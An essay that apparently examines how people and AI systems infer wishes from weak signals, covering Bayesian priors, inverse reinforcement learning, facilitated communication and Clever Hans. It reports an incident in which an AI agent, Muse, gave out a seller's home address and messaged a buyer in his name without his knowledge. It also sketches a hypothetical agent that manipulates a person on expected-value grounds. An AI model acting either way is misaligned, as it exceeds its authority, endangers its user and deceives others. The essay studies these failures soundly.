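# Inferring What People Want from Weak Signals: How the Inferrer Can Supply the Answer

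## Signals, expectations and the difference between reading and guessing

People and AI assistants often have to work out what someone wants from very little evidence. Nurses do this for patients who cannot speak, relatives for a parent in a coma, and AI assistants for users who type one short line. The interpreter draws on what the person conveyed and on what such a person would probably want. When the person conveys little, the interpreter's expectations alone can determine the answer. The interpreter may not notice, because the fluent, plausible result looks just like an answer from the person.

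In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse, Meta's new AI agent, handle the sale. According to Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, Muse accepted a buyer's offer, gave out Robb's home address and, when the buyer turned up late at night, wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb was not there and did not know about the visit. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, cautioned that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used authorization it already had. But even if Muse had general permission to arrange pickups, it could not have inferred from that permission whether Robb was at home.

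Human helpers fill gaps too. *Communication difficulties in mechanically ventilated voiceless patients in intensive care units* (Brambilla, Ausili and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with patients, relatives and staff in Italy. One nurse described a ventilated patient who was awake but unable to speak, and whom nobody could understand. The nurse lip-read the word "sugar" and thought the patient was disoriented, but he mouthed "yes, sugar" in reply. Three members of staff spent about 40 minutes offering water, asking about his family and shifting his position before they found out that he wanted to hear songs by the Italian singer Zucchero, whose name means "sugar".

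Muse and the nurse were each an *inferrer*, a person or system that interprets a signal and states what someone else wants or means. The *signal* is what the person gives the inferrer to interpret, here a marketplace listing and a silently mouthed word. The *prior* is what the inferrer expects before receiving the signal. The staff offered water and a new position, which shows what they expected a patient to ask for at eleven at night. *Authorship* of a message belongs to whoever's knowledge and intention determined its content, so Muse was the author of "Yep, I'm here!" even though the message carried Robb's name. *Projection* means reporting an answer as the person's wish when it came from the inferrer's expectations and would have been the same had the person wanted something else. The nurse came close to projection and avoided it largely because the patient would not give up.

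Signals can be weak even when a person speaks well. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) observes that people tend to leave out whatever seems obvious to them. These omissions may leave an assistant with several reasonable readings, and the assistant may find it hard to see that anything is missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) notes that a language model can give a confident answer by silently assuming values for things it never asked about, and nothing in the request marks where it did so.

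### A correct calculation that ignores the person

Bayes' rule describes how an inferrer should combine a prior with a signal. In its odds form, which Arbital's *Bayes' rule* sets out, it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are another way of writing a probability. A 90% chance of "yes" is odds of 9 to 1, or 9. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the signal is under each of the two answers. The term comes from statistics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* explains that the likelihood expresses how strongly a hypothesis predicts the data.

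Suppose a device reads yes/no answers from people who cannot speak. Nine in ten of them want to answer "yes" to a certain question, and the device detects the intended answer 60% of the time. One person's signal comes through as "no". A person who wants "yes" produces that signal 40% of the time and a person who wants "no" produces it 60% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for "yes" is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The odds of "yes" fall from 9 to 1 to 6 to 1, which is a probability of 86%, so the device reports "yes". A "yes" signal would have raised the odds to 13.5 to 1, or 93%, so the device reports "yes" whatever the person signals.

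The arithmetic is correct, but a developer who uses it to pick the more accurate device will pick one that ignores its users. A device that simply passed on each signal would be right 60% of the time, while one that always answers "yes" is right 90% of the time across people. All of the second device's mistakes fall on the one in ten people who want "no", and they get the wrong answer every time.

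A similar pattern appears in language models. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested how well models infer a user's preferences from hints in the conversation history. Leading models were right 48.9% of the time when the preference fitted a common stereotype, 41.6% when it was neutral and 33.0% when it ran against the stereotype. The models may well have picked up something from individual users, but this drop in accuracy is what one would expect if they relied a good deal on expectations about the population.

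A person can in principle overcome the prior by repeating the signal. Each further "no" multiplies the odds by two thirds again:

| "No" signals in a row | Odds for "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90% |
| 1 | 6 | 86% |
| 2 | 4 | 80% |
| 3 | 2.67 | 73% |
| 4 | 1.78 | 64% |
| 5 | 1.19 | 54% |
| 6 | 0.79 | 44% |

It takes six "no"s to outweigh the prior. Logarithms give the same result, since they turn the multiplication into addition. The prior contributes 2.20 (the natural logarithm of 9), each "no" subtracts 0.41, and 2.20 divided by 0.41 is a little over five.

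The person's position is worse than the table suggests. Because the signal is wrong 40% of the time, someone who wants "no" will produce six in a row only about 5% of the time. Otherwise, stray "yes" signals cancel some of the "no" signals, and the person has to continue until "no" leads by six. Reaching that lead takes 30 signals on average. The calculation also assumes that the signals are independent. If one fault, such as a badly placed sensor, causes all the errors, six repetitions may provide little more evidence than one. An inferrer who lets the prior influence how they read each signal ("she must have meant yes") counts the prior repeatedly, and even unlimited repetition may not be enough.

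Real people also stop trying to make themselves understood. One patient whom Brambilla and colleagues interviewed described saying one thing, having staff understand another, and giving up in frustration. The man who wanted Zucchero kept trying for 40 minutes.

### The counterfactual test

An inferrer can be highly accurate without reading the person. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes an analysis of 16 studies of surrogates, the people who decide for patients who have lost the capacity to decide. Patients stated which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios, and each surrogate separately predicted the answers, giving 19,526 pairs of responses. A surrogate's prediction might have matched because the surrogate knew the patient or because the surrogate knew what most patients choose.

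We can tell reading from guessing by changing what the person wants, holding fixed everything else the inferrer knows, and seeing whether the output changes. If it does not, and the inferrer presents the output as the person's wish, the output is a projection, even if it happens to be correct. Because signals are noisy, the outputs have to be compared over many trials. The device that passes on raw signals prints "yes" 60% of the time for people who want "yes" and 40% of the time for people who want "no", so it is reading them, though badly. The more accurate device prints "yes" every time for both groups, so it is not reading them.

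Mutual information quantifies the same idea as the amount by which learning the inferrer's output reduces an observer's uncertainty about the person's wish. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. When nine in ten people want "yes", the uncertainty about any one of them is 0.47 bits. A single signal that is right 60% of the time reduces that by about 0.01 bits. An output that is always "yes" doesn't reduce it at all, so its mutual information with the wish is zero.

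Mutual information should be measured among people about whom the inferrer knew the same things beforehand. Otherwise, a system that ignores all signals and answers "yes" for older users and "no" for younger ones could still score above zero. If the age groups differ on average, its answers will correlate with wishes across the population. Mutual information also does not measure whether answers are correct. A device that prints "no" for every "yes" and "yes" for every "no" is wrong every time, but its output preserves all the information.

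*Action-On-Item Preference Flow* (2026) describes one such measure, PerSEval, which scores programs that write personalized summaries. It compares the difference between the summaries two users wanted of the same document with the difference between the summaries the program wrote for them. It also penalizes poor agreement with what each user wanted, which guards against rewarding a program that gives each user the summary the other wanted. PerSEval only approximates the counterfactual test, because switching users may change the program's background information as well as the wish.

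Asking people whether they feel understood is not a reliable way to find out whether they were. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) measured how similar an assistant's replies to older adults were to each participant's own context and to other participants' context on the same topic. The effects specific to the participant were small, and remained significant after statistical correction in only three of six session types. Yet the 80 participants rated the assistant's tailoring to their preferences between 3.7 and 3.9 out of 5. Text similarity is a crude measure, since a reply can take account of someone's circumstances without repeating them, but the gap between the two results is a reason not to rely on the ratings.

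The counterfactual test also requires the user to have a wish that could have been different. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) distinguishes "underexpressed" intent, where the user has a specific answer in mind but has not stated it, from "indeterminate" intent, where no answer exists yet. When intent is indeterminate, a system has no preference to read, though it can help the user form one.

### When a prior is legitimate

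It is still reasonable to use a prior, because ordinary conversation would be impossible without one and, with some people, there is no alternative. People with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities typically communicate through the body, without symbols, and *Self‐determination of people with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities* accepts that observers often have to add interpretation to what they see. A teacher quoted in *Interactions between special education teachers and children with chronic complex conditions* acts on an interpretation while knowing that it is one: "The truth could be different from what I am thinking".

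Using a prior becomes projection when the inferrer presents the output as the person's own answer. Suppose nine in ten people in a woman's position want something, and her own signal is too weak to add any information. The inferrer can fairly report both facts, but reporting "She says yes" would present a guess based on other people as her answer.

The difference matters because other people act on the report. Suppose a doctor also knows that nine in ten patients want "yes", and treats the device's "yes" as the patient's own answer, read with 95% accuracy. The doctor multiplies odds of 9 by a likelihood ratio of 19, gets 171, and is more than 99% sure. But the doctor has counted the same prior twice, because this device would have printed "yes" in any case. The correct likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds should have stayed at 9. A person's own answer also has an authority that a forecast lacks,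 so a refusal of treatment counts even if most patients would have accepted.

People who intend to follow someone else's wishes can still substitute their own. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people deciding on behalf of a partner overwhelmingly said they were following the partner's wishes, but the interviews showed that they also reproduced their own decision-making when they were uncertain. In facilitated communication, where a helper supports a disabled person's hand or arm at a keyboard, helpers have written whole messages without knowing it. A software assistant can at least state its assumption or ask, which gives the user a chance to object.

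### Two kinds of error

An inferrer can go wrong by putting words in someone's mouth or by failing to hear someone who is speaking.

People sometimes answer for someone else on everyday matters. *The provision of person‐centred care for care home residents with stroke* records staff doing this for residents with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, when the question was, for example, whether they would like items in their room moved. "We're asking and we're answering now ourselves for them," one nurse said. The resident loses the chance to decide, and the harm tends to last because everyone else believes the question has been answered and stops asking. A false answer can do far more harm when it concerns medical treatment or an accusation against someone.

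A real message has no effect if nobody notices it. Tuudah, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a theory of change to improve the implementation of communication support*, quote a parent whose daughter tapped on the settee when she wanted the toilet. Some carers missed the signal, and she became annoyed and stopped using it. Someone who met her afterwards might have concluded that she had no way of asking. *Epistemic Injustice in Late-Stage Dementia* treats such neglect as a moral wrong and calls it non-verbal testimonial injustice. It occurs when prejudice about what a person with dementia can mean leads a carer to see a gesture as an empty reflex and ask a relative instead.

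Both errors can come from a strong prior. An inferrer who expects a particular answer interprets weak evidence against it as consistent with it, while one who expects no communication attributes the same evidence to reflex or confusion. One intensive care patient in the Italian interviews shook their head to show that a bandage on their nasal tube was itchy. Staff took the movement for agitation and told the patient to keep still and stay calm.

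Guarding against one error usually makes the other more common. A helper who demands stronger evidence before accepting a message will invent fewer messages but miss more real ones. Which mistake is worse depends on the question, since wrongly withdrawing treatment is harder to undo than wrongly opening a window. A better signal reduces both errors. In the yes/no example, a single "no" would overturn the prior if the device read people correctly more than 90% of the time.

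## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants

The yes/no device in the previous section had a known error rate, so a person could in principle overcome the prior by repeating the signal. When an inferrer works out what someone wants from what they do, the error rate is unknown. The inferrer has to judge how reliably the person's behaviour reflects their wishes, often from that behaviour alone, so watching for longer does not necessarily help.

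### Reward learning

Engineers meet this problem when they build systems that must learn what to aim for. A *reward function* gives higher scores to outcomes the person prefers, and *reward learning* means inferring that function from the person's observed choices. Reward learning is useful because people often cannot write the function down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat an example from earlier work: nobody knows what formula to give a robot that should scramble an egg.

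Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced *inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds behaviour that scores well. Their paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, starts from observed behaviour and looks for reward functions that would make it optimal. Economists had been estimating preferences from choices in a similar way since the 1970s. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Engineers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved route quality by 16–24%.

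Developers of language models mostly use a simpler signal. They show someone two answers, ask which is better, and train a *reward model* to predict the choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard version, the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each answer as having a hidden strength that people's choices reflect with some noise.

Inferred scores need to be the person's real ones only for some uses. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish imitation, where any scores that reproduce the behaviour will do, from learning what someone actually wants. A route planner can do well if its scores predict which roads people take, but an assistant that acts for someone in new situations needs that person's real scores.

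### Different people behind the same choices

Most reward learning assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ exp(βR(a'))

Here R(a) is the score the person gives to option a, and the sum runs over all the options. β measures how closely choices follow the scores. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and at a very large β they nearly always pick the highest-scoring option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

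Suppose someone picks A over B 73% of the time. With two options the formula reduces to

P(A) / P(B) = exp(β × [R(A) − R(B)])

The odds are 0.73/0.27, or 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. So β times the difference in reward is about 1. The choices reveal that product and nothing else, and very different people fit it:

| The person | β | R(A) − R(B) | Would rather have |
|---|---|---|---|
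| Mild preference, fairly steady choice | 1 | 1 | A, slightly |
| Strong preference, erratic choice | 0.1 | 10 | A, very much |
| Systematically chooses against their own wishes | −1 | −1 | B |

A million more choices between A and B would only measure the 73% more precisely.

Researchers can separate mild from strong preferences by assuming a scale for the rewards, as *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) does for players in competitive games. The relative sizes of preferences are easier to recover. Suppose a person picks A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. The logarithms of the odds are about 1 and 2, so the person's preference for A over C is twice as strong as their preference for A over B. This holds for any value of β, the measure of how consistently choices follow preferences, provided it is the same in both comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering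 Rationality* (2026) argues that a single fixed β describes real feedback poorly, because biases distort some comparisons more than others.

The standard methods require β to be positive, which excludes the person in the last row. But a patient could behave like this person without being perverse, by having the signals for "yes" and "no" the wrong way round. A system that assumes a positive β would misread this patient every time, like the device in the previous section that swaps every "yes" and "no".

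The 73% might not describe one person. If developers pool choices from many people, it could come from 73 people who always want A and 27 who always want B. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise choices alone cannot identify such a mixture, and researchers need people to rank three or more answers.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, extend the problem to all behaviour. They describe a person as a *reward* (what the person wants) and a *planner* (whatever turns those wants into actions, including every bias and mistake). An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they suppose the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

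Every possible reward function fits a person's behaviour. For any reward function, there is a planner that would turn it into exactly that behaviour, even if that planner simply ignores the reward and produces the behaviour regardless. The possible harm is also large, because whatever a helper does for the person, the resulting loss under some reward function is at least half the loss from the worst possible mistake.

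Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and they find that some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- The person wants nothing and would behave this way whatever they wanted.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and never makes a mistake.
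- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and fails every time.

Each of these explanations needs a description of the behaviour plus a line or two of code. No explanation can be much shorter, since each has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would have to give the size of each such effect, and people disagree about what counts as a mistake.

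This last step is an informal argument, not a proof, so the sensible explanation might still turn out to be short. But Armstrong and Mindermann also show that its opposite would be about equally short, because putting a minus sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner leaves the behaviour the same. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot distinguish what someone wants from what they want to avoid.

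Inverse reinforcement learning has a milder ambiguity that more observation can remove. Suppose a reward function gives someone 950 points for entering the kitchen and takes away 1,000 when they leave one step later. If each step of delay reduces a reward or penalty to 95% of its value, the two cancel, and the person behaves as if neither existed. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a proof that, when the inferrer has the right model of how the person chooses, behaviour determines the reward function except for, essentially, adjustments of this kind. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that observing behaviour under the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates for delay, removes this ambiguity. Observing more environments cannot resolve the planner problem, because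 Armstrong and Mindermann already assume an observer who has seen every environment.

People work out each other's wishes all the time, but a single action can fit opposite wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but Bob has been playing very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and be relying on the probabilities, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. An observer would normally settle this by watching what Alice does when Bob flirts with her, or when she glimpses his cards.

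Armstrong replies in a later post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, that this works only because observers already assume a lot about how humans behave. An agent could long for Bob but act, in every situation, exactly as a money-loving Alice would. People dismiss that possibility because such an agent would be unlike any human they know, even though her behaviour doesn't rule it out.

Armstrong makes the same point about modellers. A researcher who adjusts a model of human choice until its conclusions look sensible is projecting their own idea of rationality onto the person, though the researcher may think of this as routine tuning.

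### When a wrong model of the person does harm

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of how people choose, so it matters how wrong a model can be before its conclusions fail. Skalse and Abate prove that an inferrer who uses the noisy-choice formula with the wrong positive β will still rank every course of action correctly, if everything else in the model is right. If the aim is only to find out what the person would most like to do, the formula can be much less accurate, as long as the person takes the best action in each situation more often than any other. Assuming that people choose perfectly is much riskier, because that model tolerates no error.

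Systematic mistakes can mislead an inferrer who treats all mistakes as random noise. Someone with a weak right arm may keep reaching for whatever is on the left because it is easier. The inferrer will conclude that this person likes the things on the left, and will become more confident with every reach.

In other cases, a slightly wrong assumption about how much people discount delayed rewards, or about what their actions lead to, can produce a reward function almost unrelated to the true one, as Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. In the kitchen example, the 950 points and the 1,000 points cancel if delay shrinks rewards to 95% of their value, but if the true figure is 94%, 10 points are left over. Behaviour does not limit how large these hidden sums can be, so the remainder can outweigh what the person cares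 about. Estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely, so an error of one percentage point is easy to make.

Skalse and Abate find the same fragility when the inferrer has the right model but measures behaviour slightly wrongly. In the two-option case, someone who picks A 50.5% of the time and someone who picks it 49.5% of the time have opposite preferences, and an observer could easily mistake one for the other. Their measure of error ignores the strength of a preference, so it often overstates the harm, since a person who barely cares loses little from a wrong guess. But 50.5% could equally come from someone with a reward difference of 10 and a β of 0.002, who cares a lot but whose choices barely show it. The mistake could be serious for a patient in that position.

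Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too construct a worst case, in which a person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but the inferrer still gets what the person wants badly wrong. For this to happen, though, the person has to depart from the model on exactly the actions the inferrer observed, which they think unlikely in practice. They also prove that if behaviour responds smoothly enough to what the person wants (technically, if it is strongly log-concave with constant c), the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most 2/c times the gap between the model and the person's real behaviour.

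Hong and colleagues tested this in simulations and with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The inferrer had to work out where the pad was from how people flew. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the inferrer's model of the pilot more like the real players, its estimates steadily improved.

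The experiment is encouraging, but the inferrer had only one number to find, and the analysis assumes that a single reward function fits best. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases. The guarantee also depends on a constant, c, which reflects how sharply behaviour responds to what the person wants. When someone's movements barely depend on their wishes, which is the case that matters most here, c is small and the limit on the error is too loose to be useful.

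An inferrer with a wrong model gets no warning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that its method still returns a well-defined reward function when the model is wrong, though not necessarily the person's own. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four answers, a, b, c and d, in which an imaginary rater prefers b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time and c to b 64% of the time. These preferences run in a circle, so no set of scores can reproduce them, but the Bradley-Terry model assigns scores anyway. The fitted scores favour c and d over a and b, even though the rater's choices, measured in log-odds, favour a and b on average.

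### What the proposed remedies assume

One response is to learn people's biases from data. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes observing people on tasks where the reward is already known, to learn how their behaviour relates to what they want. For instance, an experimenter can tell players where to land and measure how far they miss the target. This assumes that people go wrong in the same way when they pursue their own goals. Learning the biases without known rewards is harder. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a 2019 attempt ran into significant practical difficulties.

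Other researchers build known biases into the model by hand. If they do this correctly, an irrational person's preferences can even be easier to infer than a rational person's, a result that *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) credits to Chan and colleagues. Someone who never makes mistakes picks A over B every time, whether they like it slightly more or far more, but how often an erratic person picks B shows how strong their preference is. The modeller has to know which bias the person has, though. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that most of these models also treat a person's way of choosing as fixed, but someone who is still getting used to a new device will change how they choose.

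A more modest version gives some choices less weight than others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* changes the rationality parameter β for comparisons where a language model detects signs of bias. This improved the learned rewards even when the detection was imperfect. The paper acknowledges a risk of paternalism, because a system that can discount what people say they prefer needs some other standard for what they really prefer.

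Armstrong's remedy is to use the assumptions people already share. People largely agree on when someone is angry and on whether drink impairs judgement, so he calls the problem "impossible in theory, doable in practice". A system could learn how people interpret one another and then interpret them the same way. A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* objected that these shared assumptions are as hard to extract from behaviour as the preferences themselves. Armstrong agreed that extracting the assumptions was no easier, but thought that both could be done by looking inside the brain at how people model their own situations. That would require much better neuroscience and a decision about which brain processes count as preferences.

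Shared assumptions can also be wrong. The Italian intensive care staff who took a patient's head-shaking for agitation interpreted it as many people would. Such assumptions are probably least reliable for people whose signals are weak or unusual.

A system could instead stay uncertain among several reward functions. This protects it from false confidence but doesn't improve the evidence. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* discusses rival accounts of someone's preferences that make identical predictions. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio between them is always 1, so their relative odds never move from where the designer's prior put them.

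Uncertainty also does not guarantee that the system will leave people alone. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent that can change what a person does, as a manipulative advert might, and that assigns a small probability to the possibility that the new behaviour shows what the person wanted all along. Suppose that leaving the person alone is worth 10 points. Interfering is worth 9 points on the likely account of the person's wishes and 100 points on the unlikely one, which has a probability of 2%. The expected value of interfering is 0.98 × 9 + 0.02 × 100, or about 10.8, so the agent interferes. To prevent this, the designer has to rule out such unlikely accounts or forbid the interference.

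Combining several kinds of feedback is probably the most practical approach, and Skalse and Abate recommend exploring it. An inferrer might use demonstrations, rankings and, where possible, direct questions. For each kind, the inferrer must make a separate assumption about how the person's wishes produce the feedback. Agreement between the kinds is good evidence only if they would not all be misleading for the same reason, as they might be if the person were trying to please whoever was watching. People may also form a preference while being asked about it, so that the way they are asked helps determine the answer.

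The inferrer can also change the situation and see how the person responds. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) shows that a biased user in one environment can look exactly like an unbiased user in another where the rewards have a different scale, so a passive observer cannot tell them apart. An experimenter who controls what the user sees has a better chance, but must still assume that the intervention changes only what it was meant to.

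## Facilitated communication and how helpers wrote the messages unawares

A helper can unknowingly alter what a person appears to want, and in facilitated communication many helpers did so for years. In this method, a *facilitator* supports the hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder of a disabled person, who points at letters on a keyboard or board. Proponents claim that the support reveals literacy nobody had detected, according to *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence* (Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, 2018). Controlled tests showed that the words came from the facilitators, most of whom seem to have been unaware of this.

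### How the method spread

Rosemary Crossley, a teacher in Australia, devised facilitated communication, hoping to reach people with autism, cerebral palsy and other conditions that make communication difficult. In 1980 she and Anne McDonald, a young woman with cerebral palsy, published *Annie's Coming Out*, a book about how McDonald came to communicate with Crossley's help. Douglas Biklen of Syracuse University introduced the method to American educators in 1990 with his article "Communication Unbound" in the *Harvard Educational Review*. According to Baker's *Facilitated Communication*, thousands of people took workshops in the next few years, and children with no language or reading skills suddenly seemed to be writing poetry and solving complex maths problems.

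Proponents' explanation made these results less surprising. According to Skeptic magazine, they believed that many people with apparently severe learning difficulties had no cognitive deficit, but could not show their intelligence because a neuromotor disorder impaired their hands and their control of speech. If so, a helper could enable them to communicate by steadying their hand, and the lack of any sign of literacy in childhood was no evidence that they couldn't read or write.

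Facilitators also had instructions not to influence the typing, and they thought they were following them. Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, in *Clever Hands* (2003), note that hundreds of facilitators reported a strong impression that the words came from the other person, and think it unlikely that so many were lying. Doubt carried a moral risk, because a facilitator who wrongly dismissed the messages would be silencing someone who had only just begun to communicate. The role was also rewarding, and McGill University lists the "saviour effect" among the things that helped facilitators deceive themselves.

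The speed of facilitated children's progress should have been a warning. Teachers often guide a child's hand at first and then gradually withdraw the help. *Analysis of “Who’s Doing the Pointing”* recounts a 1998 classroom study by Rosemary Kerrin and colleagues, who observed that children taught this way usually learn to read and write more slowly and less dramatically. Facilitated children could apparently write sophisticated sentences from the start, but many never wrote them without the facilitator.

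### What the messages led to

Baker reports that about 8% of the children typed that someone had sexually abused them, always with a facilitator's help. That figure doesn't show how many had been abused, because a message the facilitator wrote is no evidence either way. Nor did such a message help a child who had been abused to report it. doc.surf's *Facilitated communication* records that in 1994 the American Psychological Association advised against using facilitated messages to confirm or deny allegations of abuse, or to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

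The accusations continued after 1994. *Critiques of Facilitated Communication*, a bibliography maintained by opponents of the method, summarizes a 2025 news report about Kevin Plantan, who spent 10 months in jail after he was accused, through facilitated messages, of abusing his daughter. The authorities then dropped the charges and expunged his record. Another list from the same opponents, *Site bibliography*, includes a 2018 *Washington Post* article about a Florida father who could not see his family for months because he was falsely accused of raping his son.

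Anna Stubblefield, an ethics professor at Rutgers University who had trained in the method at Syracuse in 2008, facilitated for a disabled man and began a sexual relationship with him. The typed messages were the only consent she had. A jury convicted her of sexual assault. An appeals court overturned the verdict, and in 2018 she pleaded guilty to criminal sexual contact rather than face a second trial. An accusation can at least be compared with other evidence about what happened, but there was no outside fact to check this man's wishes against.

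Janyce Boynton described the problem from the facilitator's side in a 2012 article subtitled "Confessions of a former facilitator". In the early 1990s, messages she facilitated for a teenage girl, Betsy Wheaton, accused the girl's family of sexual abuse. A blinded test convinced Boynton that she had written them herself. She gave up the method and became one of its best-known critics.

Hemsley and colleagues counted at least 19 professional and advocacy organizations that warn against facilitated communication. They also found that people were still promoting it in American schools and at university workshops in 2018.

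### Movements that nobody intends

An explanation for such messages existed long before facilitated communication. In his 1852 lecture at the Royal Institution in London, *On the influence of suggestion in modifying and directing muscular movement*, the physiologist William Carpenter argued that an idea can move the muscles without any act of will, which he called *ideomotor* movement. Someone who vividly expects a movement may start to make it, and because they did not decide to move, they may not feel that they did.

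The following year the physicist Michael Faraday tested this idea on table-turning, a popular pastime in which people rested their hands on a table and waited for it to move. Enthusiasts credited electricity, magnetism, the rotation of the earth or the supernatural. Faraday suspected that the sitters were pushing, as he explained in *Faraday to the Editor of the Times 28 June 1853*. He first put a bundle of materials such as glass, clay, tinfoil and sandpaper under their hands. The table still moved, so he could build an instrument from those materials without anyone objecting that they blocked the effect.

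Faraday's instrument had to show whether the hands were moving the table or being carried along by it. He placed a sheet of cardboard under the hands, where it could slide over the tabletop, and set a light lever on a pivot fixed to the table. The lever's short arm was pinned to the cardboard, and its long arm served as a pointer. The pointer would swing left if the table moved left before the hands did, and right if the hands pushed the cardboard left before the table moved.

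When the sitters could not see the pointer, it wavered, showing that they were pushing sideways in the direction they wanted the table to go, although they believed they were pressing straight down. Faraday thought the push grew during the long wait because their fingers became stiff and numb. When he put the pointer in front of them, it stayed steady and the table stopped moving, because they could see when they were pushing and stopped. He did not tell them to hold their hands still, and some went on wishing for movement until they were worn out.

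A sceptic could reply that some unknown force moved the cardboard, which then dragged the hands along. Faraday answered that he could make the cardboard as thin as paper, or in principle remove it. The same force would then have to drag people around the room whenever they held out their fingers in the air.

### Clever Hans

Faraday's sitters only had to move a table in one direction. A horse in Berlin appeared to show that small unintended movements could also convey exact answers, such as the sum of two numbers. In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten exhibited the horse, Hans, who tapped out replies with his hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes alternating questions that nobody present could answer with questions that the questioner could. Because he alternated them, tiredness or bad temper could not explain a difference in how well Hans answered the two kinds.

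| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when the questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Tap the number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Point out a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

For the sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans heard both. In one run with the number cards, Hans tapped 14 times when von Osten held up an 8 without seeing it, and 8 times when von Osten knew what the card was.

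Pfungst then tried to find out how the answers reached Hans. He fitted the horse with large blinders and compared trials in which Hans could see the questioner with trials in which he could not. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials where he saw the questioner and 6% of the 35 where he did not. In another 11 trials, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner.

The cue was a tiny movement of the head. After asking a question, the questioner leaned slightly forward to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right number the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst and his colleagues timed the jerk and the horse's reaction with separate stopwatches and recorded an average delay of 0.45 seconds. Pfungst could also get any answer he wanted from Hans by making the movements deliberately, or make Hans fail by suppressing them.

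The horse Clever Hans moved his own leg, but the number of taps depended on what the questioner knew, so the answer came from the questioner. A disabled person's message can come from the helper in the same way. A video may show that the person moved their finger unaided without showing that they chose the letter.

Pfungst's results also show how easily a test can give away the answer. When Hans wore small blinders, he was right in 72% of the trials in which the observers were unsure whether he could see. An investigator who counted those trials as blinded would have concluded that Hans did not need to see anyone. In another test, Hans gave the correct weekday for four of 14 dates, but his keeper was standing nearby and happened to know the weekdays for those dates.

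Von Osten was sincere, and he ran experiments of his own. He thought that Hans could hear a question spoken silently in the mind, provided nothing blocked the sound on its way to the horse's ear. Hans was wrong in 19 of the 20 trials in which von Osten believed he had blocked the sound, and right in all 28 trials in which he believed it could get through. When Pfungst repeated the trials, he got some correct answers when the sound was supposedly blocked, and he did just as well when he did not even think the question. Von Osten's expectations had probably guided his head movements, which then produced the results he expected.

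### Measuring the force on a finger

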